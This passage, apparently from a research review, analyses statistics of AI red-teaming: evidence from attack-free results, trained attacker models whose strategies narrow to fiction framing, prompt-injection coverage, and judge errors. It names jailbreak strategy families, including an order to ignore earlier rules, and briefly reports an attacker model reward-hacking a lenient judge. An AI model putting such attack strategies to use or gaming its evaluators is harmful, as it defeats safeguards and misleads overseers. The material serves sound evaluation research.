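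Published reports often lack the numbers for even the simplest of these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine developers' documents, Kaur found exact counts of both failures and trials for only one result. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so the rate per response is unknown.

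### Discrimination between safe and unsafe systems

The formula for a clean result also works for an attacker that adapts. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with two success rates for the whole attack procedure: *q*₁ is the probability that it succeeds against an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. A clean trial then carries

|log₂[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]| bits

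of evidence. Kaur calls this quantity discrimination.

If an attacker breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign is nine times as likely against a safe system as against an unsafe one. It therefore multiplies the odds that the target is safe by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. If unsafe systems respond harmfully to 0.1% of the prompts on a fixed list and safe ones to 0.05%, about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response would provide as much evidence. If the attacker breaks 90% of both kinds of system, a failed campaign provides no evidence about whether the target is safe, because it is equally likely with either kind.

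A high attack success rate on weak models therefore doesn't make a clean result convincing by itself. If an attacker succeeds in 90% of campaigns against unsafe systems and 85% against safe ones, five failed campaigns provide 2.92 bits of evidence that a system is safe. That is less than the evidence from one failed campaign by the attacker with rates of 90% and 10%. These figures are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of a real attacker.

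The comparison with 4,400 prompts is also misleading because a fixed list and a campaign measure different things. The harm rates for a fixed list show how often a target fails on prompts of a certain kind. In a campaign, "unsafe" has to mean something like "breakable by an attacker with this access and budget". A failed campaign can be strong evidence that a target isn't breakable in this sense without giving the deployer an estimate of how many failures to expect among a million customers.

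### How many trials one attacker makes

One trained attacker's attempts are unlikely to be independent. The attacker tends to reuse techniques that earned rewards in training, and a target that resists a technique once will probably resist it again. Kaur therefore counts an adaptive campaign as a single trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes during it. Another trial must start afresh, with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misapply the framework in their own favour by counting probes as independent trials.

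The choice of unit can decide the result. Suppose that the judge in the invented report had counted no successes at all.

| Unit treated as an independent trial | Clean trials | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 5,000 | 0.06% of attempts |
| Goal | 500 | 0.6% of goals, at ten attempts each |
| Attacker model | 1 | 95% of comparable attackers |

The first two limits apply to further attempts and goals drawn in the same way, with the same attacker. A company that wants to know how the target would fare against other attackers needs the third limit, but testing with one attacker counts as a single trial, which sets practically no limit. Training several attackers separately would add trials, but the resulting limit would apply only to attackers trained by that method.

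The report as it stands has 25 successes on 20 goals, so a reader can estimate how closely attempts on the same goal resemble one another. To find the equivalent number of independent observations, survey statisticians divide the number of observations by a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. Here ρ is about 0.13 if the five extra successes fell on one goal, or 0.04 if they fell on five. The 5,000 attempts then carry roughly as much information as 2,300 or 3,700 independent ones, respectively. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, and it doesn't account for the similarity between goals that comes from using one attacker throughout.

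How much a report with no successful attacks can prove also depends on how many rounds of testing came before it. Developers often repair a fault and test again. If the repairs achieve nothing, a target with a failure rate of 0.57% still has a 5% chance of withstanding every attack in a new run of 520 attempts, and a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs. A report on only that last, successful run would show no sign of the remaining fault.

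*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure better suited to this process, an estimate of the probability that the next input will reveal a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen. The paper's upper limit on this probability holds whenever the testers stop, even if they stop because the limit has become low enough.

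The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1953 estimated the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If all 25 successes in the invented report were of different kinds, the estimate would be 25/5,000, so the next attempt would have about a 0.5% chance of revealing another kind. If all 25 were of the same kind, the estimate would be zero. Li and colleagues' basic guarantee requires inputs drawn independently from the product's real use. They extend it to inputs drawn in other ways, provided the tester knows how the two distributions differ, but nobody knows how an attacker model's inputs differ in distribution from those of real attackers.

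### Attacks that take several steps

A harmful outcome may require an agent to complete several steps in order, and testers sometimes start the agent at each step separately because complete successes are rare. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a four-step task where the agent failed all ten attempts at each step, and calculates how many attempts an agent could make in a campaign before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is at least 169 attempts, at 97.5% confidence, if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

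Both figures assume that the agent's chance of success at each step in deployment is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test doesn't check this, and that a limit on the average chance isn't enough. Suppose that in 10% of campaigns the agent has a method that works at every step, and in the rest it has none. Tests of separate steps would each show a 10% success rate, which suggests a 1% chance of completing two steps in two attempts, when the true chance is 10%.

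### Estimating the two success rates

To calculate discrimination, a tester needs both *q*₁ and *q*₀. Obtaining *q*₁ requires a positive control, a target with known weaknesses. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such targets but almost never report how often the attack succeeded on them. *q*₀ is harder to obtain because it requires a system known to be safe enough. A tester who can only put an upper limit on *q*₀ can still calculate a minimum for the discrimination.

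Errors in these rates matter a great deal. If *q*₀ is 10%, estimating *q*₁ at 90% when it is really 50% makes a clean campaign's effect seem ninefold when it is less than twofold. This could happen if the target recognises that it is being tested and behaves more cautiously than in use, while the control doesn't. More attempts wouldn't correct the error, because the target would behave just as cautiously in those too.

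*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. Two of them tried applying likelihood ratios to the argument. They valued the discipline this imposed but found the outputs "not directly useful". The group found the necessary probabilities "highly subjective" and the pieces of evidence overlapping. It decided not to publish numbers and used verbal grades instead, judging that the evaluations gave moderate support to claims about the tests themselves and weak support to claims about deployment.

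### Rare failures without millions of attempts

Kaur says the threshold would move if someone discovered an adaptive method for which the number of samples needed grows more slowly than 1/*p* as harms become rarer. Importance sampling, an established statistical technique, avoids 1/*p* growth in some circumstances. The tester alters the model to make the rare output common, samples from the altered model, and weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that 1,000 samples drawn this way gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples on most harmful requests.

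Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went much further by training changes to the model's weights. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2 Small, 95% of repeated runs came within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, using 128 samples per estimate after training. Ordinary sampling would take more than ten million attempts, on average, to produce one such event.

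These results show that the threshold in Kaur's theorem doesn't limit every kind of testing. They don't contradict the theorem, which covers clean results from independent attempts on the unaltered target. Yang and colleagues worked with models of at most 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than current commercial ones. They estimated how often a model would give a particular output to one fixed prompt, but an attacker can choose among countless prompts. The method also requires the model's weights, which the developer of a closed model has but its downstream deployers don't.

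## Experiments on how training changes the range of attacks an attacker finds

A success rate covers only the attacks that the attacker model tried. A low rate over 5,000 attempts is evidence that the target resists many kinds of attack if the attacker used a hundred different methods, but if it repeated one method, the rate is evidence about that method only. Several experiments suggest that training narrows the range of methods an attacker uses.

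The range of an attacker's attempts can mean their diversity or their coverage. Diversity is how much the attacks differ from one another, which a tester can calculate from the attacks alone. Coverage is how much of the space in the threat model the attacks reached, so a tester also needs a list of what that space contains. A thousand attacks that all present the request as part of a story could still differ greatly in wording and subject. Most diversity measures would rate them as diverse, even though they cover only one strategy.

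### Goals, strategies and settings

An attack on the shop's customer-service assistant has a goal, such as getting it to disclose an address or issue an undeserved refund. It also has a strategy, which is how the attacker presents the request, for example as part of a story or as an order from the shop's manager, and a setting, such as a single chat message, a long conversation or the body of an e-mail.

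A test can cover one of these well and the others badly. The invented report lists 500 goals, but its counts would be the same whether the attacker used one strategy or fifty, and the firm may have tested in only one setting. Results in one setting can be poor predictors of results in another. For instance, Shade broke Opus 5 in a far larger share of coding scenarios than computer-use scenarios.

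Even a list of goals can overstate what a test reached. When Padmakumar and colleagues tried their attackers on goals held out of training, both the trained and untrained versions scored zero on some of them because of a fault in the pipeline. The model that wrote the attackers' instructions had changed the details of these goals, so the attackers pursued different goals from the ones the judge was scoring. A reader who saw only the zeros would have concluded that the target was safe on these goals, even though they hadn't been properly tested.

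### Why a reward for success narrows the attacks

Many recent attackers learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a group of attempts at the same goal, and the judge scores each one. The training procedure then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt by comparing its score *r*ᵢ with the group's mean *r̄* and standard deviation σ:

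*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / σ

It makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose an attacker makes 16 attempts at one goal, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0. Eight attempts present the request as a story, and six of them succeed. The other eight ask for a translation, and two succeed. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages add up to +4 for the stories and −4 for the translations. After this update, the attacker will tend to write more stories and fewer translations, although translation works a quarter of the time and is a weakness the developer would want to know about. The process also reinforces itself, because the group's mean rises as stories become more common, and translations then compare even worse with it.

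The formula can't reinforce a strategy that the attacker never tries, because that strategy gets no score. If every attempt in a group succeeds, all the advantages are zero, so those attempts don't train the attacker to use other methods. More generally, a mixture of strategies can't have a higher average success rate than the best strategy in it, so a reward for success alone gives no incentive to keep a mixture. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which counteracts the narrowing but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

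### AdvGRPO and the crime novels

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) gave this explanation in *Learning to Attack and Defend* for a collapse they observed in their own attackers. They had developed a training method called AdvGRPO, which uses GPT-4.1 as a judge. It rewards attacks for success, and also for keeping to the goal, following the instructed strategy and reading coherently.

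The method produced strong attackers. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, broke GPT-4.1 with a single message on 23% of held-out goals from the AdvBench suite. After training, it did so on 79%. The researchers also made a version by removing the model's refusals with another method, without teaching it to attack, and that version reached only 22.5%. The gain therefore seems to have come mostly from learning which attacks work rather than from greater willingness to attack.

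Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three attackers that differed only in whether and how their training preserved randomness. Each wrote eight attacks for every test goal. The first attacker, which had no such mechanism, almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The second received a bonus for randomness in its opening words, which raised its score for diversity of meaning from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered its success rate from 84% to 73%. It wrote about documentaries and training courses as well as novels, but it still presented every request as part of a harmless fictional or professional scenario. A slightly larger bonus made its text incoherent. The third attacker used a newer technique for stabilising randomness, which changed neither its diversity of meaning nor its success rate.

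These results suggest that randomness in the choice of words doesn't restore a range of strategies. They are weaker evidence that training narrowed that range, because the comparison didn't include the untrained attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues inferred the collapse from a steady fall in the randomness of the attacker's output and from reading samples of it.

The narrowing may also have affected the models they trained to resist attacks. In a separate experiment they used co-training, in which the attacker and the target learn in turns. Against the co-trained target, the attack success rate on the HarmBench suite fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a collection of jailbreaks that people had written and shared online, it fell proportionally less, from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suggest that the target had been trained on too narrow a range of attacks, but didn't test this explanation.

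### Tava's three runs

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, aimed to reproduce the collapse and measured diversity starting with the untrained model. The attacker was again Qwen2.5-14B, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model. The reward was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The instructions named the forbidden behaviour but suggested no strategies, so the attacker had to find its own.

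In each round of training, the attacker received two updates, and then the target learned to refuse some of the attacks that had worked. Tava completed three runs of 12 rounds, so each attacker received 24 updates. The three attackers wrote 110,592 attacks in total during training.

After every update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks on each of 26 behaviours from AdvBench that it hadn't trained on. A separate model turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. For each behaviour *b*, Tava calculated *d*_b(*u*), the average distance between pairs of attacks after *u* updates. The measure of diversity, called attack diversity retention (ADR), compares the total with its starting value:

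ADR(*u*) = Σ_b *d*_b(*u*) / Σ_b *d*_b(0)

An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. The sums cover 25 behaviours, because the untrained attacker wrote fewer than two usable attacks on one of the 26.

Before training began, Tava set a criterion for reduced diversity. The whole 95% confidence interval for the ADR had to be below 0.75, and the success rate on first attempts had to have risen by at least ten percentage points. Further conditions excluded runs where the attacks had become unusable or the target refused too many harmless requests. Tava checked the criterion every four rounds.

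| Run | ADR after 4 rounds | ADR after 8 rounds | ADR after 12 rounds (95% interval) | First-attempt success, untrained and after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 4%, 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0%, 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0%, 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion after 12 rounds. The success rates are for attacks on the original Phi-4-mini, so the target's own training doesn't affect them. By the last update, each attacker could break the original target on all 26 behaviours within eight attempts.

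Diversity rose at first, with the ADR reaching 1.41 after one update in run 1 and 1.66 after two in run 2. A small amount of training can therefore widen an attacker's range before more training narrows it. Over each run as a whole, diversity fell as success rose, with rank correlations between −0.84 and −0.91. Diversity and success also both changed steadily with the number of updates, so these correlations don't establish that one caused the other.

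Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven families of strategy by matching each one to the most similar of seven short descriptions. The table combines the three runs.

| Family | Untrained attacker (20 successes) | First three updates (541) | Last three updates (5,616) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction or hypothetical case | 0% | 14.4% | 63.2% |
| Change of format, such as translation | 65.0% | 53.2% | 15.7% |
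| Harmless-looking backstory | 0% | 10.4% | 11.1% |
| Order to ignore earlier rules | 30.0% | 16.8% | 7.7% |
| Role play | 0% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Disguised wording | 5.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Claim of authority | 0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The attackers came to rely on fiction, as they had in the AdvGRPO study, but to different extents. At the last update, fiction accounted for 79% of successes in run 1 and 32% in run 3, where three other families each accounted for between 17% and 30%. The ADRs were 0.64 and 0.62, so by this measure the two attackers had narrowed almost equally, even though the attacker in run 1 depended mostly on one family and the attacker in run 3 used four.

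Coverage grew, though, from three families among the untrained attacker's successes to at least six among the trained attackers' late successes. Much of this increase comes from sample size, since rare families are more likely to appear among 5,616 successes than among 20. Even so, a report could truthfully say both that the training reduced diversity and that it increased the number of strategies that worked.

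### How firm the result is

Part of the measured loss may come from attacks getting longer during training. By the end, the attacks in runs 1 and 3 were about twice as long as at the start, and longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final ADRs rose to between 0.68 and 0.72. All three intervals then extended above 0.75 but stayed below 1, so a loss of roughly 30% remains, but it is less certain that the loss exceeds 25%. This comparison wasn't in the original plan.

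Embeddings are also a rough guide to strategy. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the similarity of prompts on 50 goals, using two embedding models and two lists of strategies. Changing the strategy for the same goal lowered the average similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing the goal under the same strategy lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. Tava avoided the effect of changing goals by comparing only attacks on the same behaviour, but the distances between those attacks still reflect wording and length as well as strategy. The labels for the seven families depend on the same embeddings, and no person checked the labels.

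Another weakness is that Tava chose to end training after seeing the results of update 22, when the interval in every run was below 0.75. The attacks for the final check came later, but between 47% and 74% of them were identical to attacks from the preceding checkpoint. If training had ended after eight rounds, no run would have met the criterion. The timing can't easily explain the decline, since attacks became less diverse on at least 22 of the 25 behaviours in every run, but it does make the exact figures and intervals look firmer than they are. Tava had also reserved 208 other behaviours for a final test but didn't run it.

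Every run used the same reward, co-training and techniques for keeping the updates stable, so the experiment can't identify which of these caused the narrowing. A run with a fixed target would have shown whether co-training matters, and a run with a different reward would have tested the explanation based on success alone. Both models are small by current standards and exchanged only single messages, so the size of the effect may differ in an attacker that a leading laboratory trains at much larger scale.

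### An attacker that receives its strategy in the prompt

In apparent contrast, Padmakumar and colleagues found that their more successful trained attackers also produced more diverse attacks. Training raised the best attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goals it trained on. The untrained model it started from, Qwen3-8B, still produced slightly more diverse attacks on average than the best trained versions, so both studies found some loss of diversity relative to the untrained model. They differ on the size of that loss and on how diversity relates to success.

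The experiments differ in what the attacker had to choose. Tava's attacker received only a behaviour and chose its own strategy. Padmakumar and colleagues put one generated example of the goal and one way to disguise the request into each of their 36,220 training prompts. The trained attackers tended to use what the prompt supplied, so much of the diversity in their attacks came from the prompts. They were also probably less likely to develop a preference for one disguise, because different prompts specified different disguises.

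The studies also made different comparisons. Tava compared all of each attacker's usable attacks with its own earlier ones. Padmakumar and colleagues compared finished attackers trained against different targets, and measured only successful attacks. A weak attacker might succeed with just a few easy examples and disguises, so its successes would resemble one another. A stronger attacker could succeed with more of the assigned combinations, and its successes would look more varied even if training had made its writing more uniform. More successful attackers could therefore show more diversity than less successful ones, even if each attacker became less diverse as its success rate rose during training.

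Padmakumar and colleagues ran each configuration only once and compared just a few trained attackers, so the positive relation could also be due to chance. Their result is better evidence that an attacker can become much more successful with only a slight loss of diversity if its instructions keep supplying different strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest preserving diversity by varying the attacker's instructions and training it against several targets, but they tried neither.

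### Rewards for diversity

Developers can also reward the attacker for diversity. Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward term that increased the more an attack differed from a reference set written by the untrained model. In one configuration, attacks succeeded slightly less often on the training goals but more often on the held-out ones, and the successful attacks were more diverse than the untrained model's. However, when the researchers read the attacks, they couldn't identify anything new in them.

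They then added the same term to the configuration that had worked best without it, but training collapsed and the resulting attacker rarely succeeded. They couldn't explain the collapse and lacked the computing power to investigate further. Both terms had equal weight in these runs, and a different balance might have been more stable.

Padmakumar and colleagues also saw reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the developer intended. It appeared in the project's earlier experiments, which trained attackers on one goal at a time without a diversity reward. When the goal was to obtain malware, the judge checked only whether the reply contained code, so the attacker learned to make a vague request for a security script. The researchers found no significant examples of reward hacking once they trained attackers on many goals with detailed scoring rubrics.

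A diversity reward can create the same problem, because an attacker may be able to raise its score with superficial edits or with attacks that differ from others only because they are useless. Song and colleagues reduced the risk of useless attacks by giving the diversity reward only to attacks that already worked. Against three frontier models, their attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest existing attacker when both had the same number of successes. In a small test without this condition on the reward, diversity rose further, but success on first attempts fell from 67% to 41%.

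### Coverage against a published list

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, measure coverage directly using PIAtlas, a published list of prompt injection techniques classified by how the attacker constructs the text. The version they used has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Coverage at each level is the share of entries with at least one successful injection. An attacker that breaks every scenario with the same technique would have a success rate of 100% but cover only one of the 34 techniques.

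The attacker AutoPI needs no training. A language model writes one injection for each sub-technique, then revises those that fail, using a judge's explanation of why they failed. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, AutoPI broke the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B with more than 90% of the techniques. None of the three existing attackers in the comparison succeeded with more than 65%. One of those three, trained with reinforcement learning, broke the largest share of scenarios when every attacker had the same computing budget, even though it succeeded with fewer techniques than AutoPI.

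Damianakis and Psounis cite a larger gap from another study. A search that only refined attacks that had already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time, compared with 40.0% for a search that only explored new ones. But the refining search found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the exploring search found 81.

AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because it writes its attacks from the same list of strategies that the measure uses for counting. Damianakis and Psounis try to limit this advantage by labelling every attacker's injections with one procedure that ignores what the attacker intended. They also compare attackers at equal numbers of successes and with a measure of text distance that doesn't use the list. The list covers only strategies, and the benchmark fixes the goals and where each injection appears, so a high score doesn't mean the test covered many goals or settings.

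This kind of coverage is hard for a deployer to use, mainly because it counts only techniques that worked. A low figure could mean that the attacker tried few techniques or that the target resisted most of them. If no attack succeeded, coverage would be zero even for an attacker that had tried all 132 sub-techniques many times. An argument that a target is safe depends on the techniques that failed, so the tester would also have to report how many serious attempts the attacker made with each.

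### High and low success rates from a narrowed attacker

An overall success rate is an average over strategies. If *w*ₛ is the share of attempts that use strategy *s*, and *p*ₛ is that strategy's success rate, then

ASR = Σₛ *w*ₛ*p*ₛ

A strategy the attacker model never uses has a share of zero, so it doesn't affect the result, however well it would have worked. The shares come from the model's training and instructions, and real attackers may prefer quite different strategies.

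Suppose the firm in the invented report sorted its 5,000 attempts by strategy and found the following. The limits are calculated as if the attempts were independent, which favors the firm.

| Strategy | Attempts | Successes | Upper limit on success rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 4,900 | 25 | 0.7% |
| Translation | 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Claim of authority | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The overall rate is still 0.5% per attempt. That is a good estimate of the success rate for attacks that use fiction and a loose limit for those that use translation, but it gives no information about claims of authority. A customer who pretended to be the shop's manager might succeed half the time, and everything in the report would still be true.

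A low success rate for the strategy a narrowed attacker uses most would imply even lower rates for the others if training had explored widely, settled on the strongest strategy, and used the same target as the later test. The available evidence gives some reason to doubt that training searches so thoroughly. Tava's three runs began with the same two models but ended with different mixtures of strategies, and at the last update the least concentrated attacker had the highest success rate on first attempts.

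A Google test that Damianakis and Psounis cite gives stronger evidence. An adaptive attacker that could choose its own techniques broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of a set of tool-use scenarios within 150 attempts. An attacker restricted to a single technique broke it in 64%. The adaptive attacker could also use that technique, but evidently didn't make full use of it.

The strongest strategy also varies between targets. Song and colleagues found that fictional contexts were the most common strategy in successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, while attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 more often worked by drawing out instructions step by step. An attacker that had learned to use mainly fiction while training against one model could therefore make another model look safer than it is.

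Damianakis and Psounis put the general problem as an inequality. Let *R*_c be the share of scenarios in which a target survives the best possible attacker limited to class *c* of techniques. If a test includes only the classes in a set *S*, out of all classes *C*, then

min over *S* of *R*_c ≥ min over *C* of *R*_c

The class of attack that a target resists least determines how robust it is, so leaving classes out of a test can make the target look stronger than it is but never weaker. A low success rate from an attacker whose range has narrowed is evidence about the classes the attacker used, and the target may be weaker against a class that wasn't tried.

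A high success rate is more informative, because each confirmed success shows that the target has a weakness. But the rate doesn't show whether the target has one weakness or many. If 79% of the successes depend on fiction, as in Tava's first run, a developer could train the target to resist fictional framing and see the rate fall sharply while every other weakness remained. Such training can even make other weaknesses worse. In a study that Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers added attacks based mainly on two templates to a model's safety training, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

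## Experiments on the judges that decide whether an attack succeeded

However widely an attacker searches, its success rate depends on a judge's verdict on each attempt. Judges make two kinds of error. A false positive is a failed attempt that the judge counts as a success, and a false negative is a success that the judge misses. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for their combined effect. If α is the true success rate, the reported rate will on average be

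ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes.

### How an accurate judge can be wrong about most successes

Suppose that 10 of the 5,000 attempts in the invented report really succeeded, so α is 0.2%. A judge that recognises all 10 but wrongly flags 0.3% of the 4,990 failures would report about 25 successes, about 15 of them false. It would be right on 99.7% of attempts, but its precision, the share of reported successes that are real, would be only 40%. The precision is so low because there are 499 failures for every real success. If half the attempts had succeeded, the same judge would add only seven or eight false successes to 2,500 real ones.

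A single false positive makes a goal count as broken. With ten attempts per goal and an FPR of 0.3%, a target that never failed would still have about 3% of its goals counted as broken, not far below the 4% in the invented report. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that with 50 attempts per goal and an FPR of 1%, a judge would count 39.5% of goals as broken without one real success. Both calculations assume independent errors. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of jailbreaks over long conversations, points out that errors are probably correlated, because a judge that misreads one conversation may misread similar ones. The false positives would then fall on fewer goals.

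False negatives have the opposite effect. If the judge recognised only half of the real successes and made no false positives, 25 reported successes would mean about 50 real ones. A reader who knew both error rates could rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

At low success rates, though, the answer is very sensitive to the FPR. An FPR of 0.5% would account for all 25 successes in the invented report. By the rule of three, the firm would need to have people check about 1,000 failed attempts, and find that the judge had marked every one as a failure, to show with 95% confidence that the FPR is no higher than 0.3%.

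### Equally safe systems with different scores

A judge's errors can also make equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that attackers break half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly. The measured attack success rate is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, while on the second it recognises 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Its accuracy is the same on both because the additional successes it recognises on the second system are offset by the additional failures it wrongly flags.

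Similar differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges, one rule-based and one using GPT-4, often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, though this mistake was rare with other models. Judges' error rates can also vary with the attack method. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a request may confuse the target into producing rambling or invented content, which commonly used judges tend to count as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack method.

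### The same replies under different judges

In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), Erez, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research of Europe measured how much success rates depend on the judge by having different judges score the same replies to the same attacks. They used Garak, an open-source scanner that sends adversarial prompts to a model and scores the replies. They ran 25 of its attack categories against Mistral-Small, CommandA and GPT-5-mini, scanning each model three times, and collected about 23,000 replies. Garak's own judges, most of which look for set words or patterns, scored each reply, and so did the language model Grok-4.1, using a general rubric.

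Garak's judges and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of those. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in Misleading. To estimate which judge was right, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label the replies in the 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. GPT-5.2 agreed with Garak's judges on 72% of replies and with Grok-4.1 on 89%. Garak's simple rules still did better in four categories, so replacing all of them would reduce accuracy there.

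These accuracy figures measure agreement with another language model, GPT-5.2. To check GPT-5.2, the paper's first author labelled 200 randomly chosen replies and agreed with it on 93%. GPT-5.2 had wrongly flagged 10 replies and missed four successes. Fewer than 200 of the replies were failures, so its FPR was above 5%. At that rate, a judge would wrongly flag about 250 attempts in the invented report, ten times the report's total successes. The check covered categories in which judges often disagree, so the rate may be lower elsewhere. Even so, 93% agreement is far too low for a test in which fewer than 1% of attempts succeed.

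Erez and colleagues also state that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, depending on the judge. This figure is a margin of uncertainty, not an observed change. For each category, they set the margin equal to the share of replies on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed. The two judges' success rates would usually differ by less than that, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. However, the same method gives a margin of about 40 points for the Topic category, where the two models agreed on only 59.5% of replies.

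Nguyen and colleagues found larger differences when they used three judges to score eight jailbreaking methods on 50 requests. The first judge counted a reply as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was the language model Qwen3-30B with a rubric covering whether the reply is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The first three rows below combine results from three small open-weight models, and the last covers Llama 2 7B alone.

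| Method | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Layered fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Unaltered request, 100 responses | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight methods according to the first two judges and the least successful according to the third. The researchers read 50 replies to translated requests from Vicuna, one of the models, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase but doesn't help an attacker. No judge was consistently the strictest, since the classifier scored fictional scenarios at zero and Qwen3-30B scored them at 37.3%.

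Part of the difference comes from how each procedure handled several replies to one request. The classifier saw only the reply that a separate scoring model had picked, while Qwen3-30B scored every reply, and the highest score counted. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to show which judge was most accurate. For the last row, an informal manual review found a real success on about 42% of requests, closest to Qwen3-30B's figure. Vicuna had the highest overall success rate whichever of the three judges was used.

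### Judges tested on optimised attacks

Developers usually validate judges on ordinary harmful and harmless replies, but attackers that search for high scores may produce replies of a different kind. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four widely used judges with human labels on more than 6,600 replies. The replies came from attacks on four open-weight models using five methods, some of which used a judge's scores to guide the search or select replies. On a balanced dataset, where half the replies were harmful, the judges did little better than guessing. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

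This result covers only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, so it doesn't show that judges do no better than chance on a whole test. People labelled only those replies because labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up the budget. The data therefore leave out the easiest cases, along with any successes that StrongREJECT missed. StrongREJECT's precision is also unclear, because the paper counts 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies as harmful, which is 22%, but prints the share as 78%.

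One of the five methods, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 random variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. On the model Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the methods compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. A method that makes thousands of attempts gives the judge thousands of chances to make a false positive, and then selects those false positives.

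Another method uses a judge's scores to improve the attack itself. When the judge JailJudge scored Llama 3.1 8B's replies to these attacks, it gave harmful replies higher scores than harmless ones in only 48% of random pairs, compared with 64% for a version of the method that didn't use a judge. But judges also performed poorly on replies to unaltered requests, so optimising the attacks can't explain all of their errors.

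### How training selects for a judge's mistakes

A judge's false positive rate (FPR) is an average over many kinds of reply, and training the attacker can change how often each kind occurs. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 30% of failed attempts in which the reply quotes the request at length, and makes no mistakes on other failures. If 1% of failed attempts draw such a reply, the FPR is 0.3%. An attacker that learns to draw them in 20% of its attempts would raise the FPR to 6%, and its reported success rate would also rise, even if it never caused a real violation. This could happen without any change to the judge, and a check before training would have put the judge's accuracy on failed attempts at 99.7%.

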